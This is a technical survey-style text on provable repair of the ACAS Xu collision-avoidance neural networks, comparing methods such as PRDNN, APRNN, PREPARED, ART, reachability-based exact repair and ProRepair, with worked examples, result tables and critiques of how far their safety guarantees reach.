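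Suppose the one-input network must output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The interval contains parts of two regions, which meet at 1. The key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. PRDNN lists 1 twice, once with each region's on/off pattern, because the repaired network may jump there. The smallest repair is the single change Δ₂ = −0.2, which gives outputs of −0.4 at 0.5, −0.8 on both sides of 1, and −0.7 at 1.5. The lines between these values stay within the limits, so the property holds for the whole interval.

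Point repair also works for smooth activation functions, since the value channel can use the tangent line at the activation channel's value. Repairing whole regions requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU.

*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) describes an earlier version of the idea. In it, Sotoudeh and Thakur mapped an ACAS Xu network's advisories exactly and found oddities, including a band of positions behind and to the left of the ownship where the network advised a weak left turn, towards the intruder. They already separated the two channels, but their algorithm solved for one weight at a time and added further changes greedily. They later released their region-finding code as a tool, *SyReNN* (2021), and used it to patch the same network. PRDNN's linear program replaces the greedy search and solves for all of a layer's weights together.

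### Repairing N2,9 on ten slices

Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the ten slices of φ8's box at random from those that contained violations. The linear regions on these slices gave more than 150,000 key points. The repair took 21.2 seconds: 1.5 to find the regions, 1.8 to compute the Jacobians, 7.0 to solve the linear program, and 10.9 for everything else.

PRDNN could repair only the last layer, but Majd and colleagues found that output-layer repairs were sometimes impossible in their experiments, while hidden-layer repairs always worked. The results probably differ partly because their hidden-layer repairs can switch units on and off, which PRDNN's cannot. Majd and colleagues also tested different networks and properties.

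A last-layer repair for φ8 always exists, because each score has a constant in the last layer that we can change. If we lower the constants for COC and weak left by the same large amount, one of those two will have the lowest score for every input, and their order relative to each other will stay the same. The resulting network satisfies φ8 on all ten slices and on the property's whole box, but it never advises a strong turn or a weak right turn in any encounter. A repair can therefore satisfy φ8 and still be poor, so it is important to keep the change small.

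Because the repair changed only the last layer, the two channels are identical up to that point and the second one is unnecessary. Copying the new last layer into the original network gives exactly the same outputs. The repaired N2,9 is therefore equivalent to an ordinary network, has no jumps, and can be checked directly by a standard verifier. The decoupled design thus contributed nothing to this particular repair. For a given list of points, Goldberger and colleagues could have solved the same last-layer problem by linear programming. PRDNN added the list of key points, which extended the guarantee from separate inputs to whole slices.

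Outside the specification, the repair broke none of the 5,466 good test inputs but left 290 of 5,466 counterexamples from 12 other slices uncorrected. Fine-tuning all the layers broke 650 of the good inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried fine-tuning a single layer, with a penalty on large changes and early stopping. This took under three seconds and broke fewer than 1% of the good inputs. When applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 counterexamples, which is better than PRDNN. But it offered no guarantee and got between 10 and 50 of its own training points wrong, compared with three for the original network.

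Those three errors came from a sample as large as the set of key points, so the original network was wrong on only about 0.002% of the sample. The violations are thin slivers of these slices, so training on random samples gives a network very few faulty examples to learn from. The key points, however, include the corners of every region where a violation occurs.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. Sotoudeh and Thakur used PRDNN to correct an image classifier's errors on 400 photographs, and it could do so by repairing any of ten layers. Each repair was the smallest possible for its layer, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.1 to 51.4 percentage points, depending on the layer. There was no choice of layer for N2,9.

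### "Either of two advisories"

φ8 accepts weak left or COC. A linear program cannot express "or", because all of its inequalities must hold together. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore replaced φ8 with a stricter requirement. At each key point, they checked which of the two permitted advisories the original network preferred, and required the repaired network to choose that one. (They describe the preferred advisory as the one with the higher score, because they flip the signs in the last layer so that the highest score wins, as their 2019 paper explains.)

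Besides being linear, the stricter requirement has the advantage of preventing swaps between weak left and COC at more than 150,000 inputs. It also affects the comparison with fine-tuning, because if the training labels were equally strict, some of the fine-tuned networks' errors on their own training points may have been swaps that φ8 allows.

Majd and colleagues appear to have removed the "or" in another way. Their constraint requires COC and weak left to both score lower than each of the other three advisories. Either of the two can still score lowest, but the constraint rules out harmless cases, such as those in which weak left is lowest and COC is third.

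Choosing an advisory separately at each key point can leave a gap in the proof. The corner argument works if every corner of a region has the same requirement. Suppose one corner requires COC and another requires weak left, and the repaired network has these scores:

| | COC | Weak left | Weak right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First corner | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Second corner | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Halfway between | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

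Both corners meet their requirements, but halfway between them weak right has the lowest score, which violates φ8. A repair method can prevent this by splitting such a region along the line where COC and weak left tie and using one requirement for each part. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the repair satisfies φ8 on every point of all ten slices, but they do not mention this step when describing the experiment. Without the split, the guarantee holds for regions whose corners all have the same requirement, and for the key points.

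### φ8 on its full box

The repaired N2,9 still violates φ8, with 290 counterexamples remaining. Neither the repair specification nor the tests covered φ2, which N2,9 also violates.

Extending the method from slices to the full box would require finding the corners of every linear region in five dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results that suggest the number of regions grows roughly as mⁿ, where m is the number of units and n the number of dimensions. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden units, this gives on the order of 90,000 regions for a slice and 2.4 trillion for the box.

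## Repairing a network over a whole property region

The number of linear regions is an obstacle only for methods that have to find them all. Tao and colleagues' tool, APRNN, avoids that search by dividing a property's box into small shapes with known corners. It changes the weights until each shape lies inside a single linear region, then imposes the property at the corners. In 2023 they used it to make N2,9 satisfy all five properties that apply to it, everywhere in the properties' boxes.

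PRDNN has to list the network's linear regions because its repair leaves them unchanged. APRNN moves the regions without using a second channel, so the repaired network is an ordinary one with the same architecture as the original.

### Straightening the network first

The corner check works only after the network has been made linear, as the one-input network that bends at x = 2 shows. Its output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3, but repairing it only at the two ends leaves an output of 0.532 at x = 2.

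APRNN instead first picks a reference point, here x = 1.5, and records which hidden units are on. At 1.5, the unit that computes ReLU(0.5x) is on, while ReLU(x − 2) and a third unit for negative inputs are off. APRNN then requires every unit to have the same state at both ends of the interval. ReLU(x − 2) violates this requirement because it is on at x = 3. The solver changes it to ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which switches on at 3 instead of 2, and changes ReLU(0.5x) to ReLU(x/3). The network's output is now a straight line from x = 1.5 to x = 3.

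A second step changes the output layer so that both ends meet the property:

| x | Original | Only the ends repaired | Straightened | Straightened, then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.532 | 0.167 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The final output is 0.2x − 0.2, which rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.4 and so stays within the limits. (The example also has a requirement for negative inputs, which accounts for some of the changes.)

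The same reasoning works for a five-dimensional shape, one layer at a time. The weighted sum of a unit in the first layer is linear in the input, so if it is positive at every corner of the shape, it is positive everywhere inside, and the unit is on throughout. Once this holds for the whole layer, the layer's outputs are linear over the shape, and so are the weighted sums in the next layer. After the last hidden layer, the five scores are linear over the shape, so checking them at the corners proves the property inside.

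### Why this is still a linear program

Changing the weights of an ordinary network normally introduces two kinds of non-linearity: units may switch on or off, and unknown weights multiply each other.

APRNN uses the reference point to determine in advance whether each unit should be on. It replaces the ReLU with the unit's sum for units that should be on and with zero for the rest. It also adds a linear inequality, sum ≥ 0 for on or sum < 0 for off, that keeps each unit in its state.

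To avoid the second, APRNN lets the weights vary in only one layer, along with the constants in that layer and every later one. At a given corner x, the sums in the first changed layer are

z₁ = Wx + b,

where W and b are unknown and x is a known list of numbers. The sums in the next layer are

z₂ = VDz₁ + c,

where V holds that layer's original weights, D is the known on/off pattern and c is unknown. Both expressions are linear in the unknowns. If V could vary too, the second would contain products of V and W. Tao and colleagues report that freeing the later constants improves the repairs in practice.

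APRNN can change the weights of several layers by solving a series of linear programs. Each program treats the earlier layers as fixed and already linear on every input polytope, and changes one or more of the next layers so that they are linear there too. The last program imposes the property. Every program minimises a combination of the changes in the parameters and in the outputs at the polytopes' vertices.

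If one of the programs has no solution, APRNN reports failure, but a repair may still exist. For example, the points x = 2.5, 3 and 3.5 all lie to the right of the network's corner at 2, and no straight line can meet the specification at all three, so APRNN fails. But if the user gives the first point a reference of 1.5, which is to the left of the corner, the solver has to move the corner past 2.5, and APRNN finds a repair.

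### Repairing 24 boxes

The first ACAS Xu experiment covered small areas around known faults. The networks rescale each input to span a range of about 1. On this scale, Tao and colleagues divided the properties' boxes into a grid with a spacing of 0.05, which is roughly 3,000 feet of distance, 18 degrees in each angle and 55 to 60 feet per second in each speed. They then selected 24 grid cells that contained violations.

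The repair specification required every input in the 24 boxes to satisfy all five properties, and all inputs within a box to receive the same advisory. The second condition is a robustness requirement that is not in any of the five properties.

APRNN made the six hidden layers linear over each five-dimensional input box, one layer at a time, and then repaired the output layer. This took 56 seconds. PRDNN cannot handle five-dimensional boxes, so it repaired 1,368 points sampled from them, changing only the last layer. That took 848 seconds, even though Tao and colleagues had rewritten the tool to run faster.

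Outside the 24 boxes, APRNN corrected every faulty test input and PRDNN corrected 92.58% of them, but APRNN had slightly higher drawdown (0.60% against 0.45%). This could be because APRNN changed every layer, or because it had to make the network linear across whole boxes. Requiring one advisory per box may also have increased both tools' drawdown, but there is no run without that rule for comparison.

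### Repairing all five properties

The second experiment covered the whole box of each property. Tao and colleagues used a coarser grid, with a spacing of 0.13, and cut each grid box into 120 simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles. A five-dimensional simplex has six corners.

Simplices give the repair more freedom than boxes do. A linear function of five inputs has six adjustable numbers, five slopes and a constant, so it can take any values at the six corners of a simplex. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, and a linear function that is set to chosen values at six of them has no freedom left at the other 26.

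The specification contained 27,600 simplices, and the repair took 102 seconds. The repaired N2,9 satisfies φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4 and φ8 at every input in each property's box.

φ2 and φ8 both allow alternatives, which a linear program cannot express. The repair must therefore have imposed something stricter on each simplex. For φ8, one possibility is to require weak left to score lower than the three forbidden advisories, which guarantees that either weak left or COC has the lowest score. Tao and colleagues do not explain which conditions they used.

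### What "provably safe" covers

The simplices in the repair by Tao and colleagues almost certainly cover only the properties' input boxes. Tao and colleagues call the repaired network "provably safe" and describe the simplices as covering the entire valid input space, which is much larger. The repair used 27,600 simplices at 120 per grid box, which makes 230 boxes. Cutting the properties' input boxes into pieces at most 0.13 wide also gives 230 boxes: 64 for φ1 and φ2, which share an input box, 4 for φ3, 2 for φ4 and 160 for φ8.

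Together, those boxes take up about 0.13% of the input space of N2,9. Neither the properties nor the proof covers the other 99.87%, but the network's advisories there may have changed too, because the repair changed the weights of five of the seven layers. The linear programs limit changes in output only at the corners of the simplices. Elsewhere, only the preference for small parameter changes limits them.

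The paper gives no drawdown figure for this repair. The drawdown measure from the first experiment would automatically be zero, because it counts inputs that newly violate a property and the repaired network has none. The paper also gives no fidelity figure, inside or outside the boxes. Without one, we can't distinguish this network from a useless one that always advises weak left.

Tao and colleagues also do not report checking the repaired network with a separate verifier, although its unchanged architecture would make that easy.

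### The cost of straight pieces

Straightening changes a network even where it had no fault. In the one-input example, the first step lowered the output at x = 2 from 0.5 to 0.167, even though that step imposed no requirement on the output.

The five-property repair uses large pieces. Its grid divides φ2's box into eight parts along each angle, so each part is about 45 degrees wide in both the direction to the intruder and the intruder's heading. Within each simplex, the scores can vary only linearly, so any border between two advisories must be flat. The original network is far more detailed. Its linear regions on just ten slices of φ8's box gave more than 150,000 key points, while the grid for all five properties has only about 1,800 distinct corners, since neighbouring simplices share them. The small number of corners helps explain how the repair could finish in under two minutes.

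Shared corners also restrict the repair. Suppose a unit must be on in one simplex and off in its neighbour. The unit's sum must then be zero at every corner they share, so the border between on and off must run along their common face. A unit in the first hidden layer has a single flat border across the whole input space. Inside a property's box, that border must follow the faces of the simplices, or the repair must push it out of the box so that the unit no longer bends the scores inside.

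This smoothing may sometimes be useful. The violations on the ten slices of φ8 are thin slivers, and the network disagreed with the lookup table at the φ8 counterexample that Katz and colleagues found. Removing such slivers could bring the network closer to the table. But smoothing would also remove details that the network had learned correctly.

A finer grid would preserve more detail, but halving the spacing in five dimensions multiplies the number of boxes by 32. The number of corners per box also doubles with each extra input. A box has 32 corners for the five-input ACAS Xu networks, but would have 128 for the single seven-input network that Julian and colleagues trained first.

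Tao and colleagues measured this growth on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They required correct answers when any of a chosen set of pixels changed slightly. With 16 pixels, a box has 65,536 corners, and the repair took 13,193 seconds. Covering all 784 pixels is impossible because it would require 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. The difficulty comes from the number of corners rather than the number of dimensions. In another test, each shape was the set of all blends of seven rotated copies of an image. These shapes lie in the same 784-dimensional space but have only seven corners each, and APRNN repaired the network over five of them in 59 seconds.

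### Bounds instead of corners

Tao and Thakur's *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024) presents PREPARED, a later tool from the same group that tracks a lower and an upper bound for every unit over the whole box instead of using corners. Verifiers also track such bounds, but for fixed weights. PREPARED writes the bounds as expressions in the unknown weights, and a solver looks for the smallest change that brings the bounds on the scores within the property's limits.

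In the first layer that PREPARED changes, each unknown weight w multiplies a value between known limits p and q. The largest possible product is wp or wq, depending on the sign of w. PREPARED bounds the product from above with a new variable v and the linear constraints v ≥ wp and v ≥ wq. PREPARED does the same for the upper bound of a ReLU, which must be at least zero and at least the upper bound of the unit's sum.

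The lower bound of a ReLU is harder to encode, because the exact version would need an "or" constraint. PREPARED instead uses a fixed fraction, between 0 and 1, of the lower bound of the unit's sum. The resulting bound is always valid but often too low. In later layers, the weights stay fixed and only the constants vary, as in APRNN. The program needs two bounds per unit, however many corners the box has.

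The price is that the bounds can be much wider than the true range of outputs. On the interval from 1.5 to 3, the original one-input network computes

ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) − 0.5.

The first term is at most 1.5 and the second unit is at least 0, so the upper bound is 1.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.0. The true maximum is 0.5, because the two units cannot take those values at the same x. If the repair could change only the final constant, lowering it by 0.1 would keep the output at or below 0.4, but a method that relies on these bounds would have to lower it by 0.6.

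The repair becomes even stricter when a property allows alternatives. φ2 requires at least one of the four turns to score higher than COC, and it can be a different turn at different inputs. PREPARED encodes this choice with yes-or-no variables that are set once for the whole box, so the same turn has to score higher than COC at every input in the box.

### PREPARED on the ACAS Xu benchmark

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks from the 2022 verification contest, including the ACAS Xu networks. They compared it with two loops that repair counterexamples until a verifier finds no more. One loop used APRNN on individual points, and the other used DL2, a training method that adds a penalty for violating a property.

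| ACAS Xu task | PREPARED | APRNN in a loop | DL2 in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one violated property within 10 minutes | 47 of 47 | 5 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| Repair a network for all its properties within an hour | 42 of 42 | 40 of 42 | 38 of 42 |

Of the three, only PREPARED succeeded every time. It took at most 45 seconds to repair any single property across all the contest's benchmarks.

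The comparison in the first row is less informative than it looks. Both loops probably scored low on the first task because of the shorter time limit or the settings, since they did far better on the second task, which is harder but had six times the time limit. The comparison also leaves out APRNN's method for whole boxes. Tao and Thakur reject that method as a general solution because boxes can have too many corners, but the number is manageable with five inputs, as the 102-second repair of N2,9 had already shown.

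The total of 42 networks is higher than the usual count of 35 unsafe ones because the contest applies φ1 to φ4 to all 45 networks, whereas Katz and colleagues left some out. At least seven of the 42 therefore violate only properties that Katz and colleagues did not apply to them. For instance, φ3 rules out COC when an intruder is close and directly ahead, but they did not apply it to N1,7, N1,8 or N1,9. These networks handle cases where the aircraft have at least a minute before losing vertical separation, so COC can be the right advice, and "repairing" φ3 could make a network worse.

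As with APRNN, the larger gap in the evidence is that Tao and Thakur could not measure the effect on accuracy, because the contest provides no data for it. This matters most when the repair covers φ2 alone, because lowering the constant for COC far enough satisfies φ2 at every input but produces a network that advises COC in every encounter. Requiring φ3 and φ4 as well rules out that solution. The experiment allowed each parameter to change by up to 10, thousands of times more than Majd and colleagues needed for their repairs of N2,9, although the actual changes may have been much smaller.

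The image experiments give some idea of the side effects. Tao and Thakur repaired a network that classifies small colour photographs so that it provably gave the right answer for 50 foggy images and every slight variation of them. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 79.24% to 75.25%. The loops that gave the same guarantee lowered accuracy further, to between 57% and 74%. These figures come from a much larger network and a different kind of property, so they are a poor guide to how many ACAS Xu advisories a repair would change.

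### Constraints on slopes

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) introduced the group's next method, ProGrad, which constrains how quickly the outputs change rather than the outputs themselves. ProGrad finds a small change to the weights that keeps the network's gradient within given limits at chosen inputs. The gradient is the list of slopes of an output with respect to each input. Like APRNN, ProGrad holds each unit in the state recorded at a reference point. This makes the gradient linear in the unknown weights.

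Tao and Thakur tested ProGrad on image classifiers, language models and a small network that approximates a mathematical function, but not on ACAS Xu. ProGrad's guarantees about the gradient hold only at individual points, and they leave whole regions to future work. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties limits how sharply a network's scores change as the aircraft move, but a version of ProGrad for regions could.

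## Retraining against the computed unsafe region

Retraining on random samples works poorly for the ACAS Xu networks, partly because the violations can be thin slivers that samples rarely hit. The alternative is to have a program compute which inputs in a property's box lead to forbidden outputs. The program measures how far those outputs are from permitted ones and uses that distance as the loss, the quantity that training reduces. It trains the network for a while, recomputes the unsafe inputs, and repeats until none remain.

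Retraining can change every layer at once, and unlike APRNN, it doesn't have to keep each unit on or off across a whole piece of the input box. But like the loops that Boetius and colleagues studied, the retraining loop may never end, and the network is proven safe only when the last check passes.

### Distance to the nearest safe output

The distance from an output y, a list of five scores, to safety is

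dist(y) = the minimum of ‖y − q‖ over all safe outputs q.

The distance from an output to the safe region is zero if the output is safe and positive if it is unsafe. For example, a network violates φ2 when COC has the highest score. If COC scores 0.30, strong right scores 0.26 and the other three score less, the smallest change that reaches the edge of the unsafe region lowers COC and raises strong right until they tie at 0.28. The distance is 0.04/√2, or about 0.028.

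At another input the runner-up might be weak left, and the distance would then be measured to a tie with weak left. The loss therefore handles the "or" in φ2 without a stricter substitute, whereas PREPARED requires one chosen turn to outscore COC over the whole box.

Finding the outputs to measure is harder, because a box contains infinitely many inputs. One approach bounds the outputs quickly but loosely, and another computes them exactly.

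### ART and its loose bounds

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, use bounds. Their tool computes limits on the five scores over a whole box B, and its loss is the worst case that those limits allow:

L(B) = the maximum of dist(y) over all outputs y within the bounds for B.

The true outputs all lie within the bounds, so training that reduces L(B) to zero also proves that the property holds everywhere in B.

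The loss can be large even when the violation is small. For the one-input network on the interval from 1.5 to 3, simple bounds allow an output of 1.0, although the true maximum is 0.5. The limit is 0.4, so the loss is 0.6 when the worst violation is only 0.1. Most of the training would then go toward correcting a violation that doesn't exist.

ART reduces this error by cutting the box into pieces. If we halve the interval at x = 2.25, the losses on the two halves are 0.225 and 0.475. On any piece to the right of x = 2, the loss is 0.1 plus half the piece's width, so it approaches the true value as the pieces shrink. In each round of training, ART cuts the pieces with the largest losses, up to 200 of them. It cuts each piece along the input with the highest score, where the score is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the piece's width.

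Lin and colleagues give a driving example with two inputs, in which a network must never ignore an object ahead that is stationary or approaching. The bounds allow the wrong score to exceed the right one by up to 11.875, but the largest actual gap is 6.375. After 11 rounds of training, the loss reached zero and ART had split the input box into 76 pieces.

For ACAS Xu, ART uses tighter bounds, called DeepPoly, which limit each unit by linear functions of earlier units instead of by plain numbers. It cuts the boxes into as many as 5,000 pieces before changing any weights, then trains for up to 100 rounds. A second loss trains the network to keep giving its original advisories on 10,000 sampled inputs.

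Lin and colleagues ran ART on the 36 networks that were counted as unsafe at the time. With cutting during training, ART proved all 36 retrained networks safe, and they agreed with the originals on an average of 96.10% of test inputs. Without this cutting, it proved 34 safe, and average agreement was 94.45%. The extra cutting added about 12 seconds to an average run of 58 seconds.

They also retrained the nine networks counted as safe, which supposedly needed no repair. Agreement on these networks was 96.25%, almost the same as on the unsafe ones, so most of the changed advisories probably had little to do with correcting faults. The changes could come from the loose bounds, which penalise safe behaviour, or from relearning the network's advisories from only 10,000 examples.

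Simpler training, which used the same distance as the loss but measured it only at individual points, did worse at enforcing the properties. Lin and colleagues tested two versions on eight networks that together cover all ten properties. One version used 5,000 points sampled from the properties' boxes, and the other used counterexamples from a verifier. Both failed to enforce the properties in most cases, and some of the resulting networks also lost a lot of accuracy. The counterexamples came from one pass of the verifier, so the experiment did not test searching for new counterexamples after each repair.

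### Computing the unsafe region exactly

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the bounds with the reachable set, the exact set of outputs that the network can produce from the box.

Their program passes the box through the network one unit at a time. If a unit is on for the whole set, or off for the whole set, the step is linear and the set stays in one piece. If the unit is on for only part of the set, the program cuts the set in two along the plane where the unit's sum is zero. After the last layer, each piece lies inside one linear region, and its outputs form a flat-sided shape.

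The program stores each piece as a list of corners and a table of which corners lie on which face. A linear step moves the corners but doesn't change the table. The highest and lowest values of a unit's sum always occur at corners, so the program can find them by checking the corners. Other exact methods use linear programming to find these values.

The program then keeps the part of each output shape that falls in the forbidden set and traces it back to the inputs that produce it, which is straightforward because the network is linear on each piece. For the one-input network, the program cuts the interval at x = 2, where the second unit switches on. The unsafe parts are 1.8 to 2 and 2 to 3. Their corners are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 away from the safe region, so the loss contains none of the false violation that the bounds produced.

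Yang and colleagues add up the distances at all the corners of all the unsafe pieces:

L_u(θ) = Σ ‖y(x, θ) − ŷ‖, with ŷ = y + (1 + ε)Δy.

Here θ stands for the network's weights and constants, x is a corner and y its output. Δy is the shortest step out of the forbidden set, and the small number ε carries the target ŷ just past the boundary. The worst output is always at a corner, so the sum includes it without a search. The other corners show training how far the unsafe region extends. (The overshoot ε shrinks along with the violation, so it doesn't provide a fixed safety margin against rounding.)

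Training on L_u alone needs no data from the original task, and Yang and colleagues call it non-minimal repair. Their minimal repair adds a second term that limits change:

minimise a·L_u(θ) + b·L_c(θ), with L_c(θ) = Σ ‖y(xᵢ, θ) − tᵢ‖ and a + b = 1.

Each xᵢ is a training input and tᵢ its required output. L_c measures how much the outputs change on the training inputs, although the paper describes it as a measure of how much the parameters change. Large weight changes that cancel out would not increase L_c.

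The repair runs for at most 100 iterations, each of which computes the unsafe region and then trains the network for 200 passes. The region has to be recomputed because the network's linear regions move as its weights change, so the old corners gradually stop marking the boundary of the unsafe region.

The 2021 version of the paper by Yang and colleagues paired each unsafe corner with its corrected output and added the pair to the ordinary training data. This method requires access to that data, so they tested it on a horizontal collision avoidance network whose data was available. The 2022 version does not need the training data, which matters for the ACAS Xu networks because their data is not public.

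### Results on the 35 unsafe networks

Yang and colleagues ran both of their variants and both versions of ART on all 35 unsafe networks. "Refined ART" in the table is ART with cutting during training. Agreement is the share of 5,000 sampled test inputs on which the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original.

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest agreement | Mean agreement | Highest agreement |
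|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% | 99.92% |
| Refined ART | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% | 99.92% |
| Exact, non-minimal | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% | 100% |
| Exact, minimal | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% | 100% |

On average, refined ART changed the advisory on about 189 of the 5,000 test inputs, while non-minimal exact repair changed it on 13. Even the worst network from exact repair matched its original more often than the average network from ART.

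The extra term in minimal repair raised mean agreement by only 0.09 percentage points. The comparison also favours minimal repair, because Yang and colleagues reported the best of six settings for each network but used one setting throughout for non-minimal repair. Non-minimal repair seems to preserve the network well because its loss comes only from real violations, its steps are small, and it stops once the violations are gone.

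With exact repair, agreement stayed close to its final level throughout, but in ART's runs it fell sharply in the first few iterations, in some cases to below 20%, and then rose again. Yang and colleagues suspect that ART first makes the network safe by changing it drastically and then relearns the original advisories from the training data.

Yang and colleagues attribute ART's lower agreement to its loose bounds. Lin and colleagues' own results support this, since agreement rose when ART used smaller pieces. But the methods also differ in their loss functions. ART's second loss depends only on whether the network picks the right advisory, while the exact method's L_c compares the scores. Yang and colleagues also ran ART with its default settings. Their experiment therefore shows that exact repair preserved more advisories, but not how much of the difference is due to exactness.

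### The price of exactness

Exact analysis can take very long because each unit can cut every piece in two, producing up to 2ⁿ pieces for n units. Yang and colleagues reduce the work by checking each piece with quick bounds before each layer. If the bounds prove the piece safe, the program discards it, since a repair needs only the unsafe pieces. The program also follows one piece to the last layer before starting on the next, so it doesn't have to hold them all in memory. In the 2021 version, these measures made the analysis five times as fast and halved its memory use.

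The running times, in seconds, depend heavily on the size of the property's box:

| Method | 33 networks, mean | 33 networks, range | N1,9 | N2,9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 71.4 | 66.5 to 100.3 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Refined ART | 89.2 | 85.4 to 90.1 | 84.6 | 90.4 |
| Exact | 65.5 | 7.4 to 230.1 | 7,173.2 | 3,634.9 |

For 33 of the networks, exact repair is about as fast as ART. The other two have to satisfy φ7 and φ8, which have much larger boxes. Exact repair took two hours on N1,9, about 85 times as long as refined ART, and an hour on N2,9, about 40 times as long.

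The method later became part of Veritex, a tool that Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues describe in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Veritex can save a repaired network in a standard file format so that a separate verifier can check it. According to Shaddadi's code page for the tool, *Veritex*, repairing the 33 easier networks takes about 40 minutes in total and needs 32 GB of memory. Repairing all 35 takes about 280 minutes, and Shaddadi specifies a rented machine with 48 virtual processors and 384 GB of memory for this.

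Shaddadi also warns that two runs may not produce exactly the same repaired network. A proof or an agreement figure therefore applies only to the saved network it was obtained for, and anyone who reruns the repair has to check the new network.

For networks this small, a few hours of computing time is worth spending to change so many fewer advisories, since a repair happens only once. The computing time would matter more for larger networks or networks with more inputs.

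### What happened to the reachable sets of N2,1

Yang and colleagues plotted the reachable sets of N2,1 before and after repair because an agreement figure shows how many advisories changed but not how the scores moved. N2,1 has to satisfy φ1 to φ4 and violates only φ2.

In the box that φ1 and φ2 share, both methods removed the unsafe part of the reachable set. Exact repair left the rest almost unchanged, while ART visibly changed its shape. Exact repair changed the fifth score most, which is strong right if the outputs follow the same order as the previous advisories. This fits the way the loss works, because in most of this network's violations the fifth score was the second highest, after COC, so raising it above COC was the shortest way out of the unsafe region.

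The difference was greater in the boxes of φ3 and φ4, where N2,1 had no violations. Exact repair barely changed the reachable set there, but ART changed all of it.

These plots cover one network and show two of the five scores at a time. A more basic limit is that a reachable set shows which outputs occur but not which inputs produce them. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x and 1 − x have the same reachable set but disagree at every point except 0.5. Conversely, shifting all five scores by the same amount moves the reachable set without changing any advisory. ART's second loss doesn't penalize such shifts, so the plots probably make its effect on the advisories look worse than it was.

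### ProRepair

A more recent tool, ProRepair, combines quickly computed bounds with training on individual faulty inputs. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that large changes to a network's last layers can disrupt its decisions on many other inputs, so ProRepair leaves those layers unchanged and trains the earlier ones.

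The method cuts the network in two. The early part turns an input into intermediate values, called features, and the late part turns the features into scores. In a small network, the late part has only one layer of ReLUs. The **preimage** of a property is the set of all features that the late part turns into permitted scores. If training can move the features of a faulty input into the preimage, the output will satisfy the property.

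Finding the whole preimage takes too much computation, so ProRepair searches for a small box inside it. It first centres a box on the faulty input's current features, extending 0.1 in each direction. It then computes a linear lower bound on each required inequality over the box. If every bound is at least zero, the whole box lies in the preimage. Otherwise, ProRepair moves the centre to the point in the box where the sum of the bounds for the unproven inequalities is largest, and repeats the check.

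Once it has a suitable box with centre h*, ProRepair trains the early layers to reduce ‖f(x) − h*‖, where f(x) stands for the features of the faulty input x. When this distance is 0.1 or less, the features are inside the box and the output is provably correct. If training aimed for the nearest edge instead, the features might need to change less, but the pull on them would fade as they approached the edge, and training could stall just outside the box.

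To repair a whole property, ProRepair uses similar bounds on the full network to guess the worst input in the property's box. If that input is a real counterexample, ProRepair repairs it as a point. It then halves every piece of the box that the bounds cannot yet prove safe, along the input i with the highest value of

(uᵢ − lᵢ) · Σ|wᵢ|.

Here uᵢ − lᵢ is the width of the piece along input i, and the sum measures how strongly that input affects the bounds of the unproven inequalities. The loop ends when the bounds prove every piece safe, or fails after 10,000 pieces. The bounds alone are too loose for some ACAS Xu networks, so ProRepair also runs a complete verifier when the number of pieces reaches 100 and each time it doubles after that.

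Ma and colleagues ran ProRepair and APRNN on all 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn:

| | ProRepair | APRNN |
|---|---|---|
| Networks repaired | 36 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Time per successful repair | 0.9 to 20.9 seconds | 19.7 to 26.1 seconds |
| Pieces of the property's box | 22 to 445 | more than 500 |

ProRepair took 4.4 seconds and used 150 pieces on average. When Ma and colleagues changed it to cut each piece along its widest input, it repaired 34 networks and needed more than twice as many pieces.

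The property in this experiment was probably not φ2. Ma and colleagues call it Property 2, but they require COC to have the lowest score, which means the network must advise COC everywhere in the box. φ2 only forbids COC from having the highest score. ProRepair's property format also cannot directly express φ2, because it joins inequalities with "and" while φ2 needs an "or". In addition, the 36 networks include N3,3 and N4,2, which α,β-CROWN proved already satisfy φ2.

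A network that gives COC the lowest score also satisfies φ2, so the proofs still cover the original property. But the stricter rule prevents the network from continuing a turn anywhere in the box. The lookup table penalises COC in some of those cases, so the stricter rule may make the network deviate from the table.

The comparison with APRNN is also hard to interpret. APRNN failed here to repair N2,9 for one property, although Tao and colleagues had used it to repair the same network for five. The way Ma and colleagues divided the box may explain the difference. They do not specify the shape of their pieces, but if the pieces were boxes, APRNN would have had much less freedom than with simplices.

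ProRepair's few seconds also cannot be compared with the hour that exact repair needed for N2,9, because most of that hour was spent on φ8, which the ProRepair experiments did not include.

Ma and colleagues do not report how often their repaired ACAS Xu networks agree with the originals, saying that the training and test data are not public. Lin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured agreement without that data by sampling inputs and labelling them with the original network. Agreement matters here because a network that always advises COC would satisfy this property, and ProRepair's loss has no term penalising changes to other advisories.

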